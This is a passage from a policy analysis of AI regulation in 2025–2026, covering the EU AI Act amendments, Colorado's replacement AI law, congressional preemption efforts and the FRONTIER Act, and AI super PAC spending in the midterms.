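The code came out on 10 July 2025, over two months late and 23 days before the duties on general-purpose models began. Companies had pressed the Commission to delay enforcement, but it refused (IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*). However, the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these duties, would treat signatories that did not fully implement the code immediately as acting in good faith (ANSA, 2025). The Commission also could not issue fines under these rules until August 2026. CSIS finds that even after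 these concessions, the EU regime covers more models and more kinds of harm than any US state law.

### What the EU changed in 2026

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. Companies with high-risk systems were supposed to comply from August 2026, but the technical standards explaining how to do so weren't ready, and some countries hadn't appointed the authorities that would enforce the rules. The Commission wanted the start date to depend on when standards or other guidance became available.

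Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan around and don't let anyone gain time by slowing work on the standards. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*). The Council approved it on 29 June, and the amendments took effect on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

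| Part of the act | Original date | Date after the amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce them | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Same duties for models on sale before August 2025 | August 2027 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
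| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on sale | August 2026 | December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | None | December 2026 |

The duties on general-purpose models therefore survived, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026) confirms. The most closely related changes were minor. The Commission lost the power to approve the code of practice through a binding legal act, and the AI Office became the sole supervisor of more of the systems that companies build on their own models.

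The package also changed some of the act's requirements. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but no longer have to ensure it. Machinery moved from the act's main rules into separate legislation. The new ban, however, made the act stricter. It followed a scandal over sexual images made with xAI's chatbot Grok, which suggests that a focusing event can lead legislators to add a provision even while they loosen the rest of a law.

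Postponing the high-risk rules also reduces what they will cover. According to the recitals in the European Union's final text, a system already on the market when the rules start can stay there without meeting them, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. For example, a company that launches a hiring tool in March 2027 would have had to comply from the first sale under the original dates, but can now keep selling the same design after December 2027 without complying. The 16-month delay therefore gives some systems a lasting exemption, much like the one US law gave existing chemicals.

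### Colorado replaces a law that never took effect

Colorado's 2024 act covered AI that helps decide who gets a job, a home, medical care or a place at school. It was one of the first broad AI laws in any US state, though it wasn't aimed at frontier AI. The act required companies that developed or used such systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, manage risks, assess their systems' effects and let people appeal decisions (Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026)).

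Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 with stated reservations, and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect in February 2026. He had no agreement on the changes when he signed, whereas New York's governor later settled the main changes to the RAISE Act before signing it. Colorado's legislators failed to agree on amendments in the regular session of 2025, and again in a special session that Polis called partly for that purpose (EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026)). They did postpone the start until 30 June 2026. Postponement is often the easiest thing to agree on, because neither side has to give up its position.

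It also gave opponents another regular session. By then xAI was challenging the act in court, and President Trump had issued an executive order against state AI laws. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the EU's delay among the concerns that led legislators to set up a bipartisan committee, whose recommendations became the new law. But the EU reached its agreement on the delay only a week before Polis signed the replacement on 14 May, so that agreement can hardly have prompted the committee's work.

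| Feature | 2024 act | 2026 replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers and users of AI that affects important decisions | Still broad, if the tool "materially influences" the decision |
| What they must do | Take reasonable care; manage risks; assess effects every year; inform people and hear appeals | Inform people; keep records; respect certain consumer rights |
| How it is enforced | Attorney general | Attorney general; up to $20,000 per violation |
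| When it applies | February 2026, then June 2026 | January 2027 |

As in California and New York, Colorado mostly narrowed what companies must do. Its replacement law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but still requires disclosure and record-keeping, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*. Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset* (2026) notes that the new law still applies broadly to AI used in important decisions.

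The original act would take effect unless a majority voted to change it, which should have put its supporters in a strong position. The lawsuit and the executive order weakened that position by making the act's survival less certain. By Zeckhauser's reasoning about expected benefits, a weaker law that was more likely to last could then be the better choice for them. The replacement passed with broad bipartisan support (CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*), but some of those votes may have come from legislators who preferred the original.

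### Did the delays repair the laws or weaken them?

A law that hasn't taken effect has few defenders because nobody has benefited from it yet. Companies that haven't spent money on compliance can still avoid the whole expense by getting the law changed. A long delay also gives the politics time to shift. The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, but by 2025 its leaders were calling for simpler rules to make Europe more competitive, and a US administration hostile to AI regulation had taken office.

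The AI Act offers a rough test of this idea, because its duties started at different times. The duties on general-purpose models had applied for almost a year when the amendments passed, and they survived, while legislators postponed the duties on high-risk systems, which hadn't started. But the two sets of duties differ in more than timing. The general-purpose duties fall on a few developers, mostly American, while the high-risk duties affect many European businesses, whose governments sit in the Council. Negotiators had also cut the general-purpose duties heavily in 2023, so companies had less reason to fight them.

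A law can survive a long wait before it takes effect, as the main rights in California's privacy act did for 18 months. But that act's sponsor could credibly threaten to return to the ballot, and supporters of the AI Act and Colorado's law couldn't do that in the same way.

The case for repair is strongest in the EU. Companies can't easily follow a rule when nobody has settled what compliance involves, and the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) cites late standards and late national authorities as reasons the burden was "heavier than expected". By July 2026, several standards had been out for public consultation and others were close to approval, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. If missing standards were the real problem, we would expect legislators to postpone the duties without removing them, and they mostly did this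 for high-risk systems. The softer rule on staff training and the change for machinery need another explanation.

Campaigners point to lobbying. An analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl matched the Commission's proposals with companies' lobbying messages (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies* (2026)). Such matches have the weakness already described, and here the missing standards give the Commission an obvious reason of its own. However, the standards may not be entirely independent of lobbying. A participant in the standards work told Corporate Europe Observatory in 2023 that large technology companies dominated it because they could afford the staff. That doesn't show that anyone deliberately delayed the work.

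The changes in Colorado are harder to explain as repairs. Polis objected when he signed the act, before anyone had tried to comply, and the legislature later removed the duty of care altogether instead of clarifying it or allowing more time. Some criticisms of the wording were reasonable. For example, many people feared that private lawyers would exploit its ambiguities even though the act gave individuals no right to sue, a concern legislators could have addressed in one sentence.

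Sponsors can't always avoid a delay, since companies and regulators need time to prepare. But they can include a temporary rule that applies if the standards are late, such as a duty for each company to publish and follow its own testing method. The code of practice played a similar role for general-purpose models. It was late and weaker than its early drafts, but it let the Commission refuse a delay in July 2025 without leaving developers to guess how to comply.

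## Congress, preemption and election spending, 2025 to 2026

While Colorado's legislators were arguing over their AI act, Republican leaders in Washington were trying to stop states from regulating AI at all. They failed twice in 2025. In 2026 two House members instead proposed federal safety rules for frontier developers in exchange for limits on state rules. By early December 2026 Congress had passed neither a ban on state laws nor a safety law of its own.

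### The ban that lost 99 to 1

In May 2025 Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws to that year's budget bill. The ban's prospects looked good there because the bill contained President Trump's tax cuts and Republicans could pass it through reconciliation, without 60 votes in the Senate. The House approved it by 215 votes to 214. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, who voted for the bill, later said she hadn't known about the ban and would have voted no, which would have defeated the whole bill.

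A plain ban would probably have broken the Byrd rule for reconciliation bills, so Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the commerce committee, turned the ban into a condition of federal broadband grants. He later limited the condition to states that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund.

Cruz then softened the ban to win over Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, whose state protects musicians against AI imitations of their voices. On 29 June they agreed to shorten the ban from ten years to five and to exempt laws on child safety and on people's names, voices and likenesses. But a state law would lose its exemption if it placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics argued that this condition removed most of the protection the exemptions offered. Blackburn abandoned the deal a day later and joined Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, in proposing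 to delete the ban. Early on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to delete it.

The ban's opponents included 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child-safety groups, unions, musicians and populist conservatives. Some cared more about states' rights than about AI. The industry was divided too, since Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had publicly opposed the ten-year version.

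There was less opposition to the ban than the lopsided vote suggests. Even Cruz voted to delete it once he had clearly lost. Republicans held 53 seats, so if every Democrat opposed the ban, four Republicans were enough to remove it. That thin margin made Blackburn's defection important. Most of the other Republicans who voted to remove the ban probably saw no reason to defend it once it was going to fail.

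### A second failure and an executive order

That autumn Trump asked Congress to try again. "Put it in the NDAA, or pass a separate Bill," he wrote, referring to the annual defence bill. Republican leaders left it out, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which lobbies for AI safety laws, credited a coalition of state lawmakers, parents, faith leaders, unions and whistleblowers, but ARI belonged to that coalition and had an interest in praising it. The defence bill also usually needs votes from both parties, so its managers had good reason to drop anything that might lose votes.

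Republicans in Congress had persuaded Trump to hold back an executive order while they looked for a bill they could attach the ban to. He signed an order on 11 December 2025. It instructed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also instructed the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome laws and withhold some broadband money from states that had them. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override state rules except those on child safety.

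A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the order's immediate effect was to make state laws riskier to pass and defend. The administration also lobbied state legislators directly. In 2026 it sent a letter opposing a frontier AI bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, and the bill then died in the state Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). The bill might have failed anyway, but in a state run by Trump's party, a White House objection can work much like an extra veto point.

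In March 2026 Blackburn published a draft law, the Trump America AI Act, that would have overridden some state AI laws but preserved some of the states' consumer protection powers. The same day, House Democrats introduced a bill to protect states' right to make AI laws (Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*). Blackburn's draft suggests that in 2025 she had objected to the terms of preemption rather than to preemption itself. Other opponents may have felt the same, which gave sponsors a reason to look for better terms.

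### The June draft and its critics

The most serious attempt came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. On 4 June 2026, they and two more members from each party released a discussion draft of the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. The timing was better than a year earlier. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes a remarkable shift in the administration's attitude after April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. Days before the draft appeared, Trump signed an order setting up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models.

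The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes a draft bill that would pair federal safety requirements with limits on state AI laws. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish and follow a safety plan. They would also have to hire auditors licensed by the Commerce Department to check whether they were following the plan and whether it was good enough. California's SB 53 lacks the second check. In return, the draft would impose a three-year block on state laws that specifically target the development of AI models. States could still regulate how people use AI, and general laws such as negligence would still apply.

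Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would override California's act on training data and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) points out that the draft did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

Safety groups objected mainly to preemption. ARI had already begun running ads in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose a ban on state AI laws. Its president, Brad Carson, argued that the draft would turn the existing minimum standard into a maximum and stop states from responding to new harms. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but didn't think it justified overriding the states. Bullock called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed but said it was harmful on balance because its preemption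 was so broad.

Industry and labour groups also opposed the draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), and the White House had been sceptical of any strict requirements on companies (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)). If the sponsors narrowed the preemption to satisfy safety groups, companies would have less reason to accept the audits.

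### What the FRONTIER Act changed

On 23 July the same six members introduced H.R. 9925, the FRONTIER Act, which turned one part of the June draft into a bill. The table compares the sponsors' summary of the draft with the bill (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

| Feature | Great American AI Act, June draft | FRONTIER Act, as introduced |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue | Frontier developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
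| Outside checks | Licensed auditors judge compliance and the quality of the plan | Yearly compliance audit; licensed assessors judge the plan's quality only for developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Enforcement | Fines of up to $1 million a day | The same, plus emergency orders with fines of up to $10 million a day |
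| State laws displaced | Those targeting the development of AI models, for three years | Those requiring developers to disclose, report or undergo outside checks on catastrophic risk, with no end date |

The bill was stricter in several ways. The July bill covers a startup that had spent $1 billion on AI and earned only $60 million over three years, which the June draft would have exempted from its main duties. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. This power is stronger than anything in SB 53, though the bill makes it the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on those grounds.

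The bill could weaken over time because the Commerce Department could raise the coverage thresholds but not lower them. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less than 10²⁶ operations of training, only Congress could extend the law to cover them.

The other clause defines acceptable risk as a level at which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Read literally, it would accept a 1% chance of $50 billion in damage, an expected loss of $500 million, from a model with expected benefits of $1 billion. Regulations could set stricter minimum requirements for safety plans, but the courts' treatment of "unreasonable risk" in chemical law shows how much the wording of a standard can matter.

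The July bill's preemption covers fewer subjects than the June draft's, but it would still override most of California's and New York's frontier laws, which consist largely of disclosure and incident reporting. On its face, it would leave states free to pass the measures that both legislatures had to give up, such as a ban on releasing dangerous models or new liability for harm. Whistleblower protection also falls outside the three listed subjects. The June draft included a federal whistleblower protection, but the July bill does not.

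The preemption would start as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have a year to publish their safety plans and longer before they faced licensed assessors. The bill bars states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" but doesn't define "new". If courts read the phrase to cover existing state laws, developers might not have to publish safety plans for up to a year. Senators negotiated over a similar gap in the 2016 chemical reform.

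The June draft would have let states legislate again after three years, so companies that wanted national rules to continue would have had to return to Congress. An expiring law helped produce the Clean Air Act of 1970. Permanent preemption removes the pressure to return to Congress, even if it covers fewer subjects.

The new terms won over some people, including Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent auditing of AI companies. Purser had been concerned about the June draft but called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal to date (quoted by Capitol Releases). ARI's campaign against the draft had run in Trahan's state, so support from safety groups could make it easier for her and other Democrats to back the bill. That support would do little to persuade a White House that disliked strict requirements.

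### Where the two proposals stood in December 2026

The June text was a discussion draft, which Congress can't enact until a member introduces it. The Speaker referred the FRONTIER Act to two House committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists no action after that. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September.

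Neither proposal had become law by early December. Any bill still pending when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, though its sponsors can reintroduce it.

### Did the first hearings limit what Congress would consider?

Congress had been discussing AI regulation for three years by then. Leach (2026) argues in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* that the early discussions narrowed the options. Leach analysed all six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, which included 15 hours of testimony from 21 people. Leach classified the witnesses by background, then looked for recurring stories about what AI is and what government should do about it.

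Leach found that the witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry. They used these stories to argue for some forms of regulation and to dismiss others as infeasible or even anti-American. Leach chose the earliest hearings because the political theorist Langdon Winner argued that society has the most freedom to shape a technology when it is new, before investment and habit make the first choices hard to reverse.

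This is good evidence of who got to speak, but weaker evidence that their framing limited later laws. Leach writes as a critic of the industry, and a reader with different assumptions might classify the same testimony differently. Some witnesses with industry backgrounds also didn't take the industry's side. At the final hearing, former employees criticised their old companies, and at the first, OpenAI's Sam Altman proposed licences for powerful models. The subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, later proposed a licensing system themselves.

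A stronger test would compare how often later bills included the options that witnesses dismissed in 2023 with how often they included the options that witnesses favoured. The FRONTIER Act would be some evidence against Leach's argument, because it includes a power to halt a model's development. But members of Congress introduce many bills that never pass, so early framing could still have influenced which ideas they treat as realistic.

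### Two networks spend on the midterms

AI companies and their investors also tried to influence who would sit in the next Congress through super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025 with about $100 million, supports light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. Its largest donors include the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Public First supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. AI super PACs spent a total of $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker cited by Stan (2026) in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

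The two networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, the New York assemblymember who co-wrote the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him in the June Democratic primary, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores came second. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) gives a slightly lower combined figure of $21.3 million, or 42% of the two networks' primary spending.

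Bores's primary loss is weak evidence that sponsoring an AI safety law hurt him. The side that supported him spent nearly twice as much as the side that opposed him, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, so voters weren't choosing between regulation and no regulation. The result may still discourage other legislators, who might reasonably fear an $8 million campaign against them even if they doubt it would work.

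### Why a high win rate proves little

After the primaries, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending up to late October had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". In the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

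A super PAC can build an impressive win record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network whose strategy the AI super PACs copied.

| Fairshake's races in 2026 | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Its candidate was the clear or likely favourite | 74 of 74 | 100% |
| Competitive | 10 of 18 | 56% |
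| Both together | 84 of 92 | 91% |

Fairshake's 91% win rate depends almost entirely on how many safe races it entered. Candidates it backed won 10 of the 18 competitive races, one more than expected if each had an even chance, and 18 races are too few to tell a small effect from luck.

Defeats are hard to interpret for the same reason. If a network spends most where its candidate is in trouble, the money could help and the candidate could still lose. To estimate the effect, researchers would need to compare each result with a forecast from before the spending began, or find similar races where the network spent nothing. Money spent on a safe seat can also buy goodwill from a future committee chair, which wouldn't appear in election results.

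### Does public concern reach legislators?

In a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025, just before the House voted for the ten-year ban, 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development. Respondents gave up nothing by answering this way, and their answers don't show which rules they wanted or whether the issue would change their vote. Gilens and Page's results also suggest that broad public support often isn't enough to pass a law.

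Voters acted on their concerns most clearly where the effects were local. In November 2026 they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan. Chow (2026) writes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres also helped shape key races. Congress had already noticed the issue, and on 16 September, while the 11 AI bills waited, the House passed a bill on data centres' energy costs, the Associated Press reported. The bill would only require state regulators to consider charging data centres for the full cost of the new power they need.

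Households can see a data centre's effect on their electricity bills, whereas the risk of a catastrophe from a frontier model is uncertain and shared by everyone. As Olson's theory would predict, people organise more readily against data centres than against that risk. Anger about data centres could still help a safety bill by making legislators less willing to side with AI companies, but a law that does nothing about dangerous models could also satisfy that anger.

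Some evidence suggests that supporting AI regulation isn't a serious electoral risk. Fiefia, whose Utah bill the White House had opposed, later unseated a sitting state senator. The super PACs' caution also suggests this, since campaign finance observers told Sledge that the networks had realised how unpopular AI had become. Neither fact shows that voters chose a candidate because of frontier AI.

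Public opinion has been more effective at stopping unpopular proposals than at passing popular ones. The ban on state AI laws failed twice, but its opponents only had to preserve the status quo, while supporters of a federal safety law have to change it. Democrats won control of Congress in November, so another attempt to pass the ban on its own is less likely to succeed. A strict safety bill will still need Republican votes to reach 60 in the Senate, and then Trump's signature.
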